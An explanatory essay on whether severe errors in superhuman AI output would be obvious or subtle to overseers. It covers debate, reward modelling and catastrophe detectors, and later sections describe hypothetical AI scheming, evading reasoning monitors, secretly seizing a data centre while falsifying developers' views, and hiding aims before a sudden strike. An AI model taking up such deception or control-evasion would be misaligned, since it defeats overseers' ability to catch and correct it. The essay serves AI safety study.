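# Would serious errors in superhuman AI work be obvious or subtle?

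## The question and what depends on it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check an AI system's work before anyone relies on it, or watch the system while it acts. An overseer is the person or group that decides, with or without AI help, whether to accept the work. An output is anything the system produces or does, such as a plan, a program, a proof, a piece of advice or an action in the world. Oversight is easiest when the overseer knows more than the system. When the system is more capable than its overseers, they may be unable to tell good work from excellent work, so it becomes important whether they would at least recognise work that leads to disaster.

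Suppose a ministry of agriculture asks such a system how to rid the country of an insect that destroys a third of its grain. One plan is to burn every infested district, including villages, without warning the residents. Another is to release insects carrying a gene that spreads through the population and makes the females sterile. This second plan includes trial data, cost tables and replies to the usual objections, but on page 31 it wrongly assumes that the pest never breeds with a wild relative that pollinates most of the country's fruit. Any official who reads the first plan will reject it, even without knowing any entomology, but the ministry may well approve the second.

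The hope is that dangerous outputs will mostly resemble the first plan. Ranking two expert plans takes nearly as much expertise as writing them, but refusing a monstrous one takes much less. If really dangerous errors always look monstrous, people will still veto the disasters, even if they approve some mediocre plans and reject some brilliant ones. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a paper largely from the UK's AI Security Institute, thought it plausible that human error is "anticorrelated with the severity of error", meaning that the worse a mistake is, the less likely people are to miss it, but they were far from confident. Three of them later helped to write *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which raises the opposite worry. It argues that training AI systems to win human approval concentrates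 their remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

The two claims can both be true, and even the hopeful one needs more than a correlation between how serious errors are and how easily reviewers spot them. The expected loss from any class of errors is the number of errors, times the share that reviewers miss, times the harm each one does. Suppose reviewers miss half of the errors that cost $1,000 and 1% of those that cost $10 million. Each error made then costs $500 on average in the first class and $100,000 in the second. Although reviewers miss the worse errors at one-fiftieth the rate, those errors still cause more total loss unless they are also at least 200 times rarer.

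### Supervising work that people cannot judge unaided

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise systems whose work they cannot evaluate on their own. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) traces the term to 2016, when it described the problem of stretching a small amount of human supervision over the training of an AI system; by 2022 researchers were applying it to systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. The problem arises during training, well before anyone signs off a plan. Developers train many systems by rewarding outputs that people approve of, which reinforces whatever wins approval, including hidden flaws. This push towards the checker's approval is called optimisation pressure. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer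 before a human judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. Bodkin and colleagues see progress in limited scenarios but know of no documented case in which a leading AI company has used such a protocol in production.

Recursive reward modelling is another proposal of this kind. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a person gives feedback on a system's behaviour. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict that feedback and supplies the reward that trains the system. For harder tasks, the procedure is repeated, and the system from one round helps the person evaluate the system in the next. To help a person evaluate an AI novelist without reading every draft, for instance, assistant systems would summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. For an AI system that does research, an AI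 reviewer would check whether it ran its experiments properly.

All this rests on an explicit assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues support it with an analogy from the theory of computation: finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponentially long, while checking a proposed trip is quick. But the overseer of the pest plan lacks the complete list of things to check that a round trip provides, and has to ask whether the plan survives every serious objection, including those that nobody has raised. Leike and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in the proposal. The person must split the evaluation into parts that leave nothing out, because the next system may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggest having one AI system propose the split and another criticise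 it for omissions, but they leave open whether small mistakes in one round grow into larger ones in the next. They list outcomes with delayed effects, such as those of a new gene in an existing ecosystem, among those that people find hard to evaluate directly.

### Low stakes and high stakes

How much a missed error matters depends on whether people can fix the problem later. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), made this distinction in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a setting low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. A system that sorts a company's email is a fair example. It will misfile some messages, but somebody will complain and the developers will retrain it.

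In Christiano's formal version, ρ is the largest difference that any single decision can make, k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on fresh data, and T is the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, on the order of ρk√T. A hundred times as many decisions would then cause only about ten times the loss, and the average loss per decision would approach zero as T grows. The guarantee is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

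In a high-stakes setting, a single decision can do irrecoverable harm, so good average performance is not enough. Leike and colleagues give the example of a cooking robot that might use poisonous ingredients and has to learn to avoid them without ever using them. Christiano split the alignment problem into handling low-stakes settings and handling catastrophes, and admitted that he did not quite know how to formulate the second part.

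Some designers try to turn a high-stakes use into a low-stakes one. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI that does research in an offline data centre, which its developers wipe after every run. They try to show that the few bad actions it could take would not do unacceptable damage. To be safe, they assume that every error is as harmful as possible. In a footnote, they mention that one could instead argue that the human judges whose verdicts train the system would catch the most severe errors. They concede that the low-stakes assumption probably fails for the most dangerous superhuman systems, and they express their hope about severity when discussing those systems.

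Subtle errors can do harm even when the stakes of each decision are low, because retraining corrects a system only if somebody can tell its bad decisions from its good ones. Christiano described a world full of safeguards in which no single decision matters much, yet things still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

### The catastrophe detector

To train a system out of rare disastrous actions, developers need to be able to tell which actions are disastrous. Several lines of research start by assuming they can. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), Christiano assumed an oracle that judges, from a record of what a system observed and did, whether its behavior was catastrophic. For a weak system, the oracle could be a quality analyst. The developers search for situations in which the system does something the oracle judges catastrophic, train the system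 against each one, and continue until they find no more. Christiano noted that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that "look inoffensive to a human judge", and concluded that the judge should be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the system in training.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried the method at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They too assumed an oversight process able to detect catastrophes in arbitrary new examples, and they picked a task in which the assumption was reasonable. A language model continued short stories, a second model filtered out continuations that injured a character, and an injury the filter missed counted as the catastrophe. The researchers chose injuries partly because people without special training can recognise them. Contractors searched for sentences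 that the filter wrongly let through, and the team trained the filter on what they found. After this training, finding a new failure took a contractor 26 minutes instead of 13 with a software aid, and 44 instead of 20 without it. The remaining failures were less egregious, and the injury in them was more often implied than stated.

In those stories, the errors that were harder to see were also milder. This fits the hope that more serious errors are easier to see, but the study's design favoured this result because it could not count an injury that no human labeller recognised.

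The assumption is plainest in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, by the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group. The Center imagines an AI engineering assistant M that answers a project description x with a proposed action M(x), and a detector C that flags any action leading to large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. It studies the probability that C flags M(x) when the assistant misbehaves too rarely for anyone to find an example. In an appendix, the Center acknowledges that nobody currently knows how to build C. By default, it pictures C as a weaker, trusted AI system that has more time to think than the assistant, can question the assistant about each part of its proposal, can run its own experiments, and may flag whatever it does not understand. Flagging on that basis could block useful plans, because the parts of a superhuman plan that a weaker checker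 cannot follow may be the parts that make it worth having.

A poor detector could still be useful. The Alignment Research Center expects to be able to tell a treacherous assistant from a benign one if the weaker system used as a detector has even a small chance of recognising each disastrous action. The method fails if the detector has no chance of recognising some disastrous actions and the assistant knows which ones. The Center gave the detector a lower priority because it judged that its methods for estimating probabilities were more likely to fail than the search for a usable definition of catastrophe. Whether that was the right order depends on how many disastrous actions the detector has no chance of recognising, and Christiano and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have disagreed about this.

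### Severity, visibility and the checker

A blatant failure is one that a competent overseer would recognise as serious on an ordinary inspection. A subtle failure is one that would look like sound work to the same overseer on the same inspection. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI agents, makes a similar distinction between "visible failures" and "silent defects". None of these terms measures severity, which is how much damage an error does. In everyday life, both blatant and subtle errors can do a little damage or a lot.

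| | Blatant | Subtle |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | A can of petrol next to a lit stove | Carbon monoxide leaking from a blocked boiler flue |
| **Minor** | A misspelt name on a birthday cake | A kitchen scale that reads three grams heavy |

The hope that serious errors will be obvious amounts to a claim that the upper right-hand cell, for problems that are both serious and hard to notice, is nearly empty, or will be for the work of AI systems. Carbon monoxide is at least one example from outside AI that belongs in that cell. It can kill, and people installed alarms because they can barely sense it.

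The threshold for a "severe" error is a matter of choice. In 2016, Christiano's example of a catastrophe was a self-driving car that speeds through a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The Alignment Research Center calls a car hitting a pedestrian undesirable but not catastrophic, and reserves "catastrophic" for things that must never happen, such as the destruction of all life on Earth.

Whether an error is visible also depends on when somebody looks. The overseer might notice the flaw in the pest plan at review, if an entomologist reads page 31 and objects. Field staff might notice it while the plan is under way, when their traps start to fill with sterile pollinators. Fruit growers might notice it later, when the orchards stop bearing. This is a latent flaw, one that does no visible harm until particular conditions arise, in this case the two species meeting. Noticing a failure in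 progress helps only if people can still stop it, and nobody can recall a gene that is already spreading through wild insects.

Much of the disagreement over oversight is about which of these moments people can rely on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch AI agents' errors and that testing before release cannot cover everything the agents might do, so people must also supervise them as they run. Bowkis and colleagues observe that in most fields later work exposes the mistakes that reviewers missed. They are concerned about research into whether an AI system is safe to release, where a missed mistake may come to light only when the system causes harm.

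Finally, whether an error is obvious depends on who is checking, what tools they have and how much time they can spend. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that people would eventually understand most actions of the first very powerful systems if they investigated for long enough, but that they lack the time to do this for every action. An overseer with a thousand working hours and ten thousand actions to check has six minutes for each, so a flaw that takes a day to find is in practice subtle. Ziegler and colleagues write that a developer might pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs closely during training, but could not do the same for hundreds of millions afterwards. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of work to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI systems produce anything that experts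 could not understand. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI already writes at least three quarters of the companies' new code, and they quote an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Two kinds of evidence bear most directly on how many errors are both severe and subtle, and they have opposite weaknesses. In an experiment with planted errors, researchers put known mistakes into a piece of work and count how many a checker finds. If they plant twenty and the checker finds eight, the catch rate is 40 per cent. Nobody can calculate this rate for ordinary work, because nobody knows how many errors it contains. The weakness of these experiments is that they test only the errors an experimenter thought of planting, and Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make mistakes unlike human ones. For example,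 they imagine an AI system doing research that gives a test file a name revealing the file's purpose to the model being tested, a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make or to look for.

Case histories of failed bridges, funds and medicines involve real stakes and real experts, but people write them because something went wrong. Nobody writes a case history of a proposal with a severe error so obvious that it was rejected immediately, so the record makes severe errors look subtler than they are overall. The record also omits latent flaws that have not yet met the conditions that trigger them, which has the opposite effect.

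## The arguments over whether dangerous errors would look sound

### Why checking may be enough

The hopeful case starts from the fact that people can often judge work they could not have done themselves. Someone who could not build a hearing aid can tell whether she hears better with it, and an editor who could never write a thriller will notice if the last chapter is missing. Yudkowsky had argued that people could not check the most important outputs of advanced AI. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, replied that this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, and that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He listed this among disagreements that he stated mostly without argument, so the claim rests on an appeal to experience.

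Jan Leike, who led the 2018 work on recursive reward modelling and later helped lead OpenAI's alignment research, based his plans on the same gap. Leike (2022) named human evaluation with AI assistance as one of three parts of OpenAI's approach to alignment, and gave five reasons for optimism about the whole approach.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) tests how well AI systems check advanced mathematics. Three models wrote solutions, human annotators marked each step right or wrong, and each model then marked its own steps. The share of steps a model marked correctly was consistently higher than the share it had got right when writing the solutions. This is only limited evidence that models can catch their own errors, because a model could get this result while missing most of them. A model that approved every step would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps that were right, so its two scores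 would be equal. To score higher at marking, it would only have to reject more wrong steps than right ones.

Vetoing disastrous plans seems to require less accuracy than fully evaluating every plan. Suppose an overseer can judge a plan's value to within 20 points on some scale. She can't reliably rank a plan worth 70 above one worth 60, but she will never mistake a plan worth minus 1,000 for either of them. This works only if her errors don't grow with the stakes. The official who approves the release of sterile insects overrates that plan by the value of most of the country's fruit, because he doesn't know the fact that makes it a disaster.

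A better reason to expect vetoes to be easy is that one bad enough flaw is sufficient to reject a plan, and somebody else can point it out. An official who would never have thought of the wild pollinator can still follow an entomologist who tells him about it. Christiano relies on a similar idea when he suggests that developers could search for an AI system that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals. People would then have to judge objections but not find them. But when no objection arrives, they have to decide whether the plan is sound or the search was poor, and they may not be able to tell which from the plan itself.

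### Yudkowsky's argument from consequences

Yudkowsky makes the opposing case in items 28 to 30 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. In item 28 he argues that a system smarter than its overseers will consider options that they do not, so they cannot examine all the possibilities themselves. In item 29 he adds that its outputs affect a vast world that people only partly understand, so nobody can tell from looking at an output whether its effects will be good.

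Yudkowsky's item 30 is about a pivotal act, his term for a use of AI large enough to stop anyone else from building a system that destroys the world. If people cannot already perform such an act, he reasons, the AI must be using facts they do not know, and they are not competent to work out everything its plan would do. He concludes that if an output could save the world, people could not make it safe by checking it first.

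The argument in item 28 is a weaker objection to having an overseer veto plans than to having her rank them. An overseer who reviews one plan does not need to know about the thousand others the system considered and dropped. But the wider search changes the sort of plan that reaches her. Her sense of how plans go wrong comes from things people have tried, and the system may have chosen something nobody has tried.

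Item 29 also applies to human plans. Nobody who approved the first railways could foresee all their effects, and societies have coped with such uncertainty by starting small, watching what happens and stopping when it goes badly. Uncertainty about consequences therefore makes a plan too dangerous to approve only if the harm is one that a trial would miss or that nobody could reverse. Yudkowsky argues near the start of his list that the harm would be irreversible, because the first serious failure of a powerful enough system would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Whether he is right depends on how a catastrophe would unfold, and in particular on whether a takeover or a gradual loss of control would have to involve steps that people would notice.

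Item 30 moves from "people could not have made this plan" to "people cannot check it", and that step is doubtful. A round trip through a network, for instance, can be very hard to find but quick to check. Elsewhere in the list, Yudkowsky gives an example that supports both sides. He writes that people in the thirteenth century who were shown the design of an air conditioner would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they do not know. They could still build one and feel that it cools the air, but they would have no idea what else it might do.

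He also sets a very high standard, counting an AI as much weaker than humans in a domain if they can "fully understand" all the effects of what it does there before it acts. He says nobody could give such a guarantee about an equally clever human who was trying to fool them. The argument is much stronger against a system that is trying to deceive than against one that makes honest mistakes. With honest mistakes, the danger depends on how often a plan happens to be both disastrous and convincing. A system searching for such a plan puts the overseer at risk if even one exists within its reach.

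Christiano rejects the idea of a pivotal act. He thinks AI systems could reduce the danger through many contributions, none of them decisive, such as advancing alignment research or demonstrating the risks convincingly. He expects early powerful systems to learn skills on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects that at first involve many people. He also thinks it quite possible that most of their scientific knowledge will come from explicit reasoning that human scientists would recognise. If he is right, overseers would receive a long series of modest outputs and could test many of them before relying on the next.

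Christiano does not claim that this will hold at every level of capability. In a footnote to the same essay, he lists difficulties he considers as serious as those Yudkowsky raises. An AI might tamper with the sensors people rely on, using facts so unfamiliar that people could not recognise the tampering even after examining the proposed actions for a very long time. It might also take years for many bad actions to have effects that people could understand, and by then the world might be too complex for them to tell whether those effects were good or bad. Both men therefore accept that disastrous outputs can look sound, but they disagree about whether such outputs will arrive before AI systems have done enough checkable work to help with the problem.

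Christiano's appeal to research and development also has a limit. An engineer usually checks a new pump by switching it on. When trying a design might itself cause a catastrophe, the overseer has to judge it from the drawings, so the relevant experience is that of reviewers who judge work before anyone has tried it.

### What "checkable" has to mean

Much of this dispute arises because the two sides mean different things by "checking" an AI's work. Yudkowsky makes a good case that people could not trace all the effects of a superhuman plan. Christiano's experience suggests that people can often confirm that something works as intended. To veto a disastrous output, an overseer has to rule out catastrophic effects before anyone uses it, which is easier than tracing every effect but harder than confirming the intended one.

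*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people can safely use an AI system without understanding how it works, as long as they can verify its output. Its examples are predictions of how proteins fold and new mathematical proofs. These examples favour the argument because each is a single definite claim. A laboratory can confirm a protein's shape without learning whether a medicine based on it would be safe. The same paper cites thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects.

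Efficiency ratings for portable air conditioners show how a check can confirm the wrong thing without anybody cheating. Christiano and John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, once debated models with a single hose, which push air out through the window, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. Official ratings suggested that this reduced efficiency by 20 to 30%. In *Preregistration*, Wentworth reported that 80% of the weight in those ratings falls on a test in which the air outside is only 3°F (1.6°C) warmer than the air inside. He also cited an estimate that a reduction of that size in the ratings implies roughly zero efficiency when the difference is 15°F (8.3°C). If that estimate is right, a buyer can feel cold air at the vent and see a respectable official rating even though the machine is nearly useless on a hot afternoon.

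Even with a formal proof, a serious error can look sound. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes the claim an author makes in words, the artefact a computer runs, such as a formal theorem or a statistical script, and the resulting verdict. When a proof-checking program accepts a proof, the formal theorem follows from the axioms, but the program cannot confirm that the theorem means the same as the sentence in the paper. An AI system that only has to get its translation of that sentence accepted can keep revising it until the program accepts a theorem that may mean something different. The overseer still has to read the translation, but this is usually less work than reading the proof because the translation is shorter.

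*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that a checker's approval must depend on whether the work is correct, that checking must take far less effort than producing the work, and that the checker must stay reliable when a system trains to win its approval. The paper contends that such checkers exist today only for formal matters like proofs, running programs and the rules of games, and that human raters fail the last requirement when the training pressure is strong enough.

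### Which errors survive a check

An imperfect check changes the mix of errors as well as their number. In an invented example, a body of work contains 100 errors, 90 of them obvious and 10 subtle. A reviewer catches 95% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. A second reviewer, who is equally good but has independent blind spots, then checks for the remaining errors.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total | Subtle share |
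|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| After one check | 4.5 | 8 | 12.5 | 64% |
| After a second check | 0.2 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 97% |

An optimist can point out that one check removed seven in eight errors and reduced the number of subtle ones, so the rising share of subtle errors is no reason to stop checking. A pessimist can reply that the first reviewer found 87.5 errors and the second fewer than six, and that all eight remaining subtle errors will still be there if the second reviewer has the same blind spots as the first. Both are right, but neither can say how much harm is left, because the table doesn't show how severe the errors are. A single error that could ruin a country has probably been removed if it was among the 90 obvious ones, but there is an 80% chance that it survived the first check if it was among the 10 subtle ones.

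The example also shows why reviewers may be too confident. Of the 87.5 errors that the first reviewer catches, 85.5 are obvious, or about 98%, so it looks to her as though the system's mistakes are almost always obvious. If the work had started with 20 subtle errors instead of 10, she would have caught only two more, and her impression would have been much the same.

So far the reviewer has removed errors without changing the system that makes them. Training the system on her verdicts teaches it to stop making the errors she catches, but does much less to discourage the ones she misses. It may even teach the system to make more of them if producing work with hidden flaws is an easier way to win approval than doing good work. Suppose that after training, the same amount of work contains 45 errors instead of 100, but only 5 are obvious and 40 are subtle. The reviewer now catches about 13 errors,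 down from 87.5, and will reasonably think that the system has improved a great deal. But about 32 errors get past her, up from 12.5.

Training need not go this way, and it should reduce both sorts of error where honest work is the easiest route to approval. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* simulated the simpler case of picking the best-scoring candidate from a pool of up to 4,096, using a checker whose scores correlated with true quality at 0.5. This gained about half as much quality as picking with a perfect checker, so the poor checker was wasteful but did no harm. That result depends on the scores tracking quality as well among the top candidates as elsewhere. The paper contrasts it with work by Gao and colleagues (2023), who optimised against a fixed checker that had learned what to approve. The checker's score kept rising, while their measure of true quality rose and then fell.

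The danger is similar when developers train against a monitor that reads a system's reasoning. Yudkowsky argues that this selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites two 2025 papers as finding that such training can encourage concealment. Christiano largely agrees about the underlying problem. He doubts that there is any reward people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to pursue as hard as possible, and he is most hopeful about schemes in which the checker gets smarter along with the system. So his disagreement with Yudkowsky is over whether checkers can keep up. Researchers have begun to test, on human evaluators, how far training for human approval shifts errors towards subtle ones.

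### When the work is safety research

These arguments matter most when the AI's output is alignment research. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) summarised OpenAI's plan as building a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human ability and using it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. People would then have to judge its research on whether the next system is safe. If they approve a bad answer, they may rely on it and build a dangerous system.

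Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider how the research could go wrong even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which do not. Saying whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy because nobody can write down the rule, but people do it reliably. The worrying tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on a small, safe model implies about a large, dangerous one. Safety research has many such tasks because developers cannot give a possibly dangerous system the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does.

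Human researchers make mistakes on such tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI-made research are likely to be harder to spot:

- Training for human approval removes mostly the mistakes that people notice.
- AI systems make mistakes that do not resemble human ones.
- Copies of the same system share weights (the numbers fixed in training) and training data, so their mistakes go together.
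- The volume of research may be too great for people to see how its parts depend on each other.
- Some of the arguments may be ones that no human can follow.

These reasons are not equally strong. The first, the selection argument, applies wherever developers train on human verdicts. Unfamiliar mistakes could be harder or easier to catch, since a reviewer may overlook a strange error because she has never seen one like it, or notice it because no colleague would have made it. The last reason applies only if making a superhuman system safe requires arguments beyond human understanding, and nobody knows whether it does. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how errors in AI research compare with errors in human research. They concede that many current AI errors are relatively easy to catch, but expect this to change as people give AI systems tasks that are harder to verify.

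One argument is that a safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study in it is right. In one example, ten papers each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective, but all ten rely on the same unproven account of how AI systems behave. Suppose the developers start with even odds, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the system is honest as if it is scheming. If the developers treat the papers as independent, they calculate the odds that the system is honest as 3 to the power of 10, or about 59,000 to 1. Now suppose that, after all the results are in, there is still a one in ten chance that the shared account is false, and that the papers would then provide no evidence. The chance of scheming would still be one half in that case, which makes the overall chance about 5%, roughly 3,000 times higher than the developers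 think.

A reviewer who reads the ten papers one at a time will find nothing wrong with any of them. Breaking the question into smaller ones, the standard approach in scalable oversight, does not help much either, because the error arises when somebody combines the answers. Bowkis and colleagues think that existing methods, including debate and recursive reward modelling, lack a good way to combine answers that are uncertain and depend on each other.

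Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, goes further and calls this sort of failure the most likely route to human extinction. He criticises research on AI control, which aims to prevent disaster even if an AI system is working against its developers. He thinks most of the danger comes from "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but isn't. In his story, a company asks an AI of roughly human ability how to align a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability. The AI gives a plausible but wrong answer, and the company goes ahead because nobody can test the answer without building the superintelligence. Asking the AI to criticise its own proposal may not help, because arguments that satisfy these particular researchers are easier to find than a real solution. Wentworth lists variants of this story but gives no evidence of how likely it is compared with deliberate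 sabotage.

Shlegeris, who works on AI control, replied that preventing sabotage is clearly valuable and that slop would probably be much harder to deal with if the AI was also scheming. In the comments on Wentworth's post, the two then discussed an example in which an AI answers a numerical question that would take a person eight hours, and the user worries that it will sometimes lie blatantly. Shlegeris suggested asking for the reasoning and running the question again in different words, since even a brilliant liar would struggle to produce two consistent explanations for the same false answer. Wentworth objected that a typical lie would be a natural mistake on that question, or a wrong answer that most experts believe, rather than a random number, so the same error could easily turn up twice. He claimed that solving the problem would take more than asking twice, but not that it would be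 very hard.

That exchange shows that "blatant" is ambiguous, since a lie can be obvious to the system that tells it but hard for a reader to notice. Shlegeris's proposed method is good at exposing arbitrary errors but poor at exposing errors that people find natural, and training for approval tends to leave those natural-seeming errors behind.

Another commenter asked whether progress elsewhere would expose the problem. If AI systems were solving old puzzles in physics and making surprising predictions that came true, people would know the systems could produce more than slop. Wentworth answered that the same systems could produce excellent work where people can verify it and slop where they can't. Evaluators of hard-to-verify work have predictable biases, and an output that plays to those biases can score higher than a good one. In a further reply, a commenter suggested that early systems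 might not need to align a superintelligence, only to build successors at least as trustworthy as people, which the commenter considered notably easier. People would then have less to check, but somebody would still have to judge whether the successors were trustworthy.

How much of this judging people could do well depends on the kind of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some work, they can watch a number improve. In ordinary empirical science, they can test their interpretations against experiments and mathematics, and they have a fairly good record. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and disagreements last for generations. He regards much alignment research as ordinary science, but considers threat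 models, overall strategies and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) largely conceptual.

He therefore proposes to automate the empirical part first and use it to improve the checking of the rest. AI systems could run large numbers of experiments on oversight methods, or study how far a system's good behaviour in easy cases carries over to hard ones. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that this could produce AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts, without major conceptual advances. He sets the bar at human level because people already evaluate research by top experts. Even at that level, he notes, a scientist may have no assurance that an AI was trying to get its research right, whereas she usually has good reason to think so of a colleague.

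The boundary between empirical and conceptual work is less firm than would suit this plan. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a seemingly well-defined task, such as probing an AI system for bad behaviour, involves many judgement calls about which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results. Those judgements affect the safety case, which is conceptual even when all its evidence comes from experiments. Carlsmith acknowledges that point about safety cases, and also that experiments on checking conceptual work are harder to run because there is often no agreed right answer to score against.

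Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitute tests in which researchers know the right answers. Researchers could see whether oversight methods help non-experts judge tasks that only experts find easy to judge. Or they could use research projects that finished after an AI system's training data ends, so that the researchers know the answer but the system does not. Both tests are limited to errors that some human has been able to recognise, so a good result would provide little evidence about arguments that no human can follow.

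## Whether a catastrophe must pass through steps overseers would notice

After an overseer approves a bad plan, someone still has to carry it out, which usually takes money, materials, access to machines and time. Even if the plan looked harmless at review, people may catch the danger later, because doing great harm takes many actions and some of them would attract attention.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, describes how he and two colleagues examined how an AI system could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change. They concluded that it would be very hard but not impossible. The system would have to adopt that aim, gain control of physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for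 long enough, and keep going after society began to collapse. Much of this would be hard to hide. In the climate scenario, international monitors would have to overlook the production of a few hundred million tonnes of powerful greenhouse gases. In the disease scenario, the main obstacle was that some communities would see the epidemic coming and isolate themselves.

But an AI system might take the conspicuous steps last. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer, points out that a system that had already taken control would have no reason to hurry. It could do the rest in full view, because nobody could stop it. Visible steps therefore protect people only if somebody sees at least one of them, recognises the danger and can still stop the system before the harm is irreversible.

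### Ten chances to notice

Suppose a catastrophe takes ten steps to become irreversible, and overseers have a 20% chance of noticing each one. If those chances are independent, the overseers miss all ten steps about 11% of the time (0.8^10). They notice at least one step the other 89% of the time, so even poor vigilance gives good protection when there are enough steps to notice.

Now suppose that half the time the overseers can't notice any of the steps, perhaps because the steps take place on unmonitored computers or depend on science that nobody knows. The rest of the time, they have a 40% chance of noticing each step. The average chance per step is still 20%, but the chance of noticing at least one of the ten falls to about 50%.

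| Steps before the harm is irreversible | Chance of noticing at least one, if independent | Chance if overseers are blind half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 50% |

Each extra step raises the overseers' chance of noticing in the middle column, but in the right-hand column that chance can never exceed 50%. If only three of the ten steps come before the point of no return, the overseers' chance of noticing in time is slightly below 50%, even when the chances at each step are independent.

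An organisation could test its vigilance by staging suspicious steps and counting how many its staff report. But the average would be 20% in both columns, so it would also have to check whether the misses cluster. As with planted errors, the test would leave out anything nobody had thought of.

### Seizing control early

In 2022, Shlegeris argued that the typical catastrophic action by an AI system would be fairly easy and wouldn't need a scientific breakthrough. In his story, AI systems already do a lot of useful work but still depend on people. One of them writes software for the data centre it runs on, and secretly gives itself control of the computers there. It then falsifies some of what the developers see, and they keep building more capable systems without realising what it has done. After about a month, the AI is strong enough to act openly, by securing its data centres and having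 factories built.

The engineers who review that software, or the monitoring programs that scan it, could notice the first step. After that step succeeds, most of the evidence passes through computers that the AI controls, and the overseers can't trust watchdog programs in the same data centre either. Everyone can see the factories, but by then it is probably too late. If the overseers have a 20% chance of catching the first step and no chance afterwards, their overall chance is 20%, however many steps follow. They could improve on that with evidence from outside the data centre, such as a network provider's own traffic records, which might reveal the AI during the month it spends in hiding.

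Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that this story was too narrow, because an AI might instead break into somebody else's computers, or persuade or threaten people into giving it resources. Shlegeris agreed that these routes were possible, and said they fitted his main point that the AI would take resources from others in a way that stopped people from observing it or interfering. These routes involve more outsiders, so more people might notice something.

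Habryka also guessed that in the most likely catastrophe, the most reckless developer would already have given the AI almost complete control of its data centre and its own training, so the AI would not have to steal anything. The developer would keep supplying it with resources unless it openly signalled hostility. The crucial step would then be a business decision that everyone in the company knew about. He added that preventing an early seizure of control was necessary but not enough, because a much more capable system could later kill almost everyone by other means.

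### A strike prepared out of sight

Yudkowsky expects something much more sudden. In his list of dangers on the website of MIRI, the research institute he helped to found, he writes that an AI with harmful aims would want to hide them until it was nearly certain of winning once it acted openly. His usual example is nanotechnology, specifically self-copying machines too small to see, which others have analysed in theory but nobody has built. In this scenario, the AI gets an unwitting person to do a little laboratory work, the resulting machines spread around the world unnoticed, and everyone dies at about the same time.

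Several people would see part of this, but each would see an ordinary transaction. A supplier would receive an order, somebody would accept a payment, and a laboratory worker would follow instructions. An overseer who kept a record of all the system's messages would have most of the evidence, but she would need to understand the new technology to know what it meant. She would have to work that out before the technology began to spread, because she would have no time left after the first open move.

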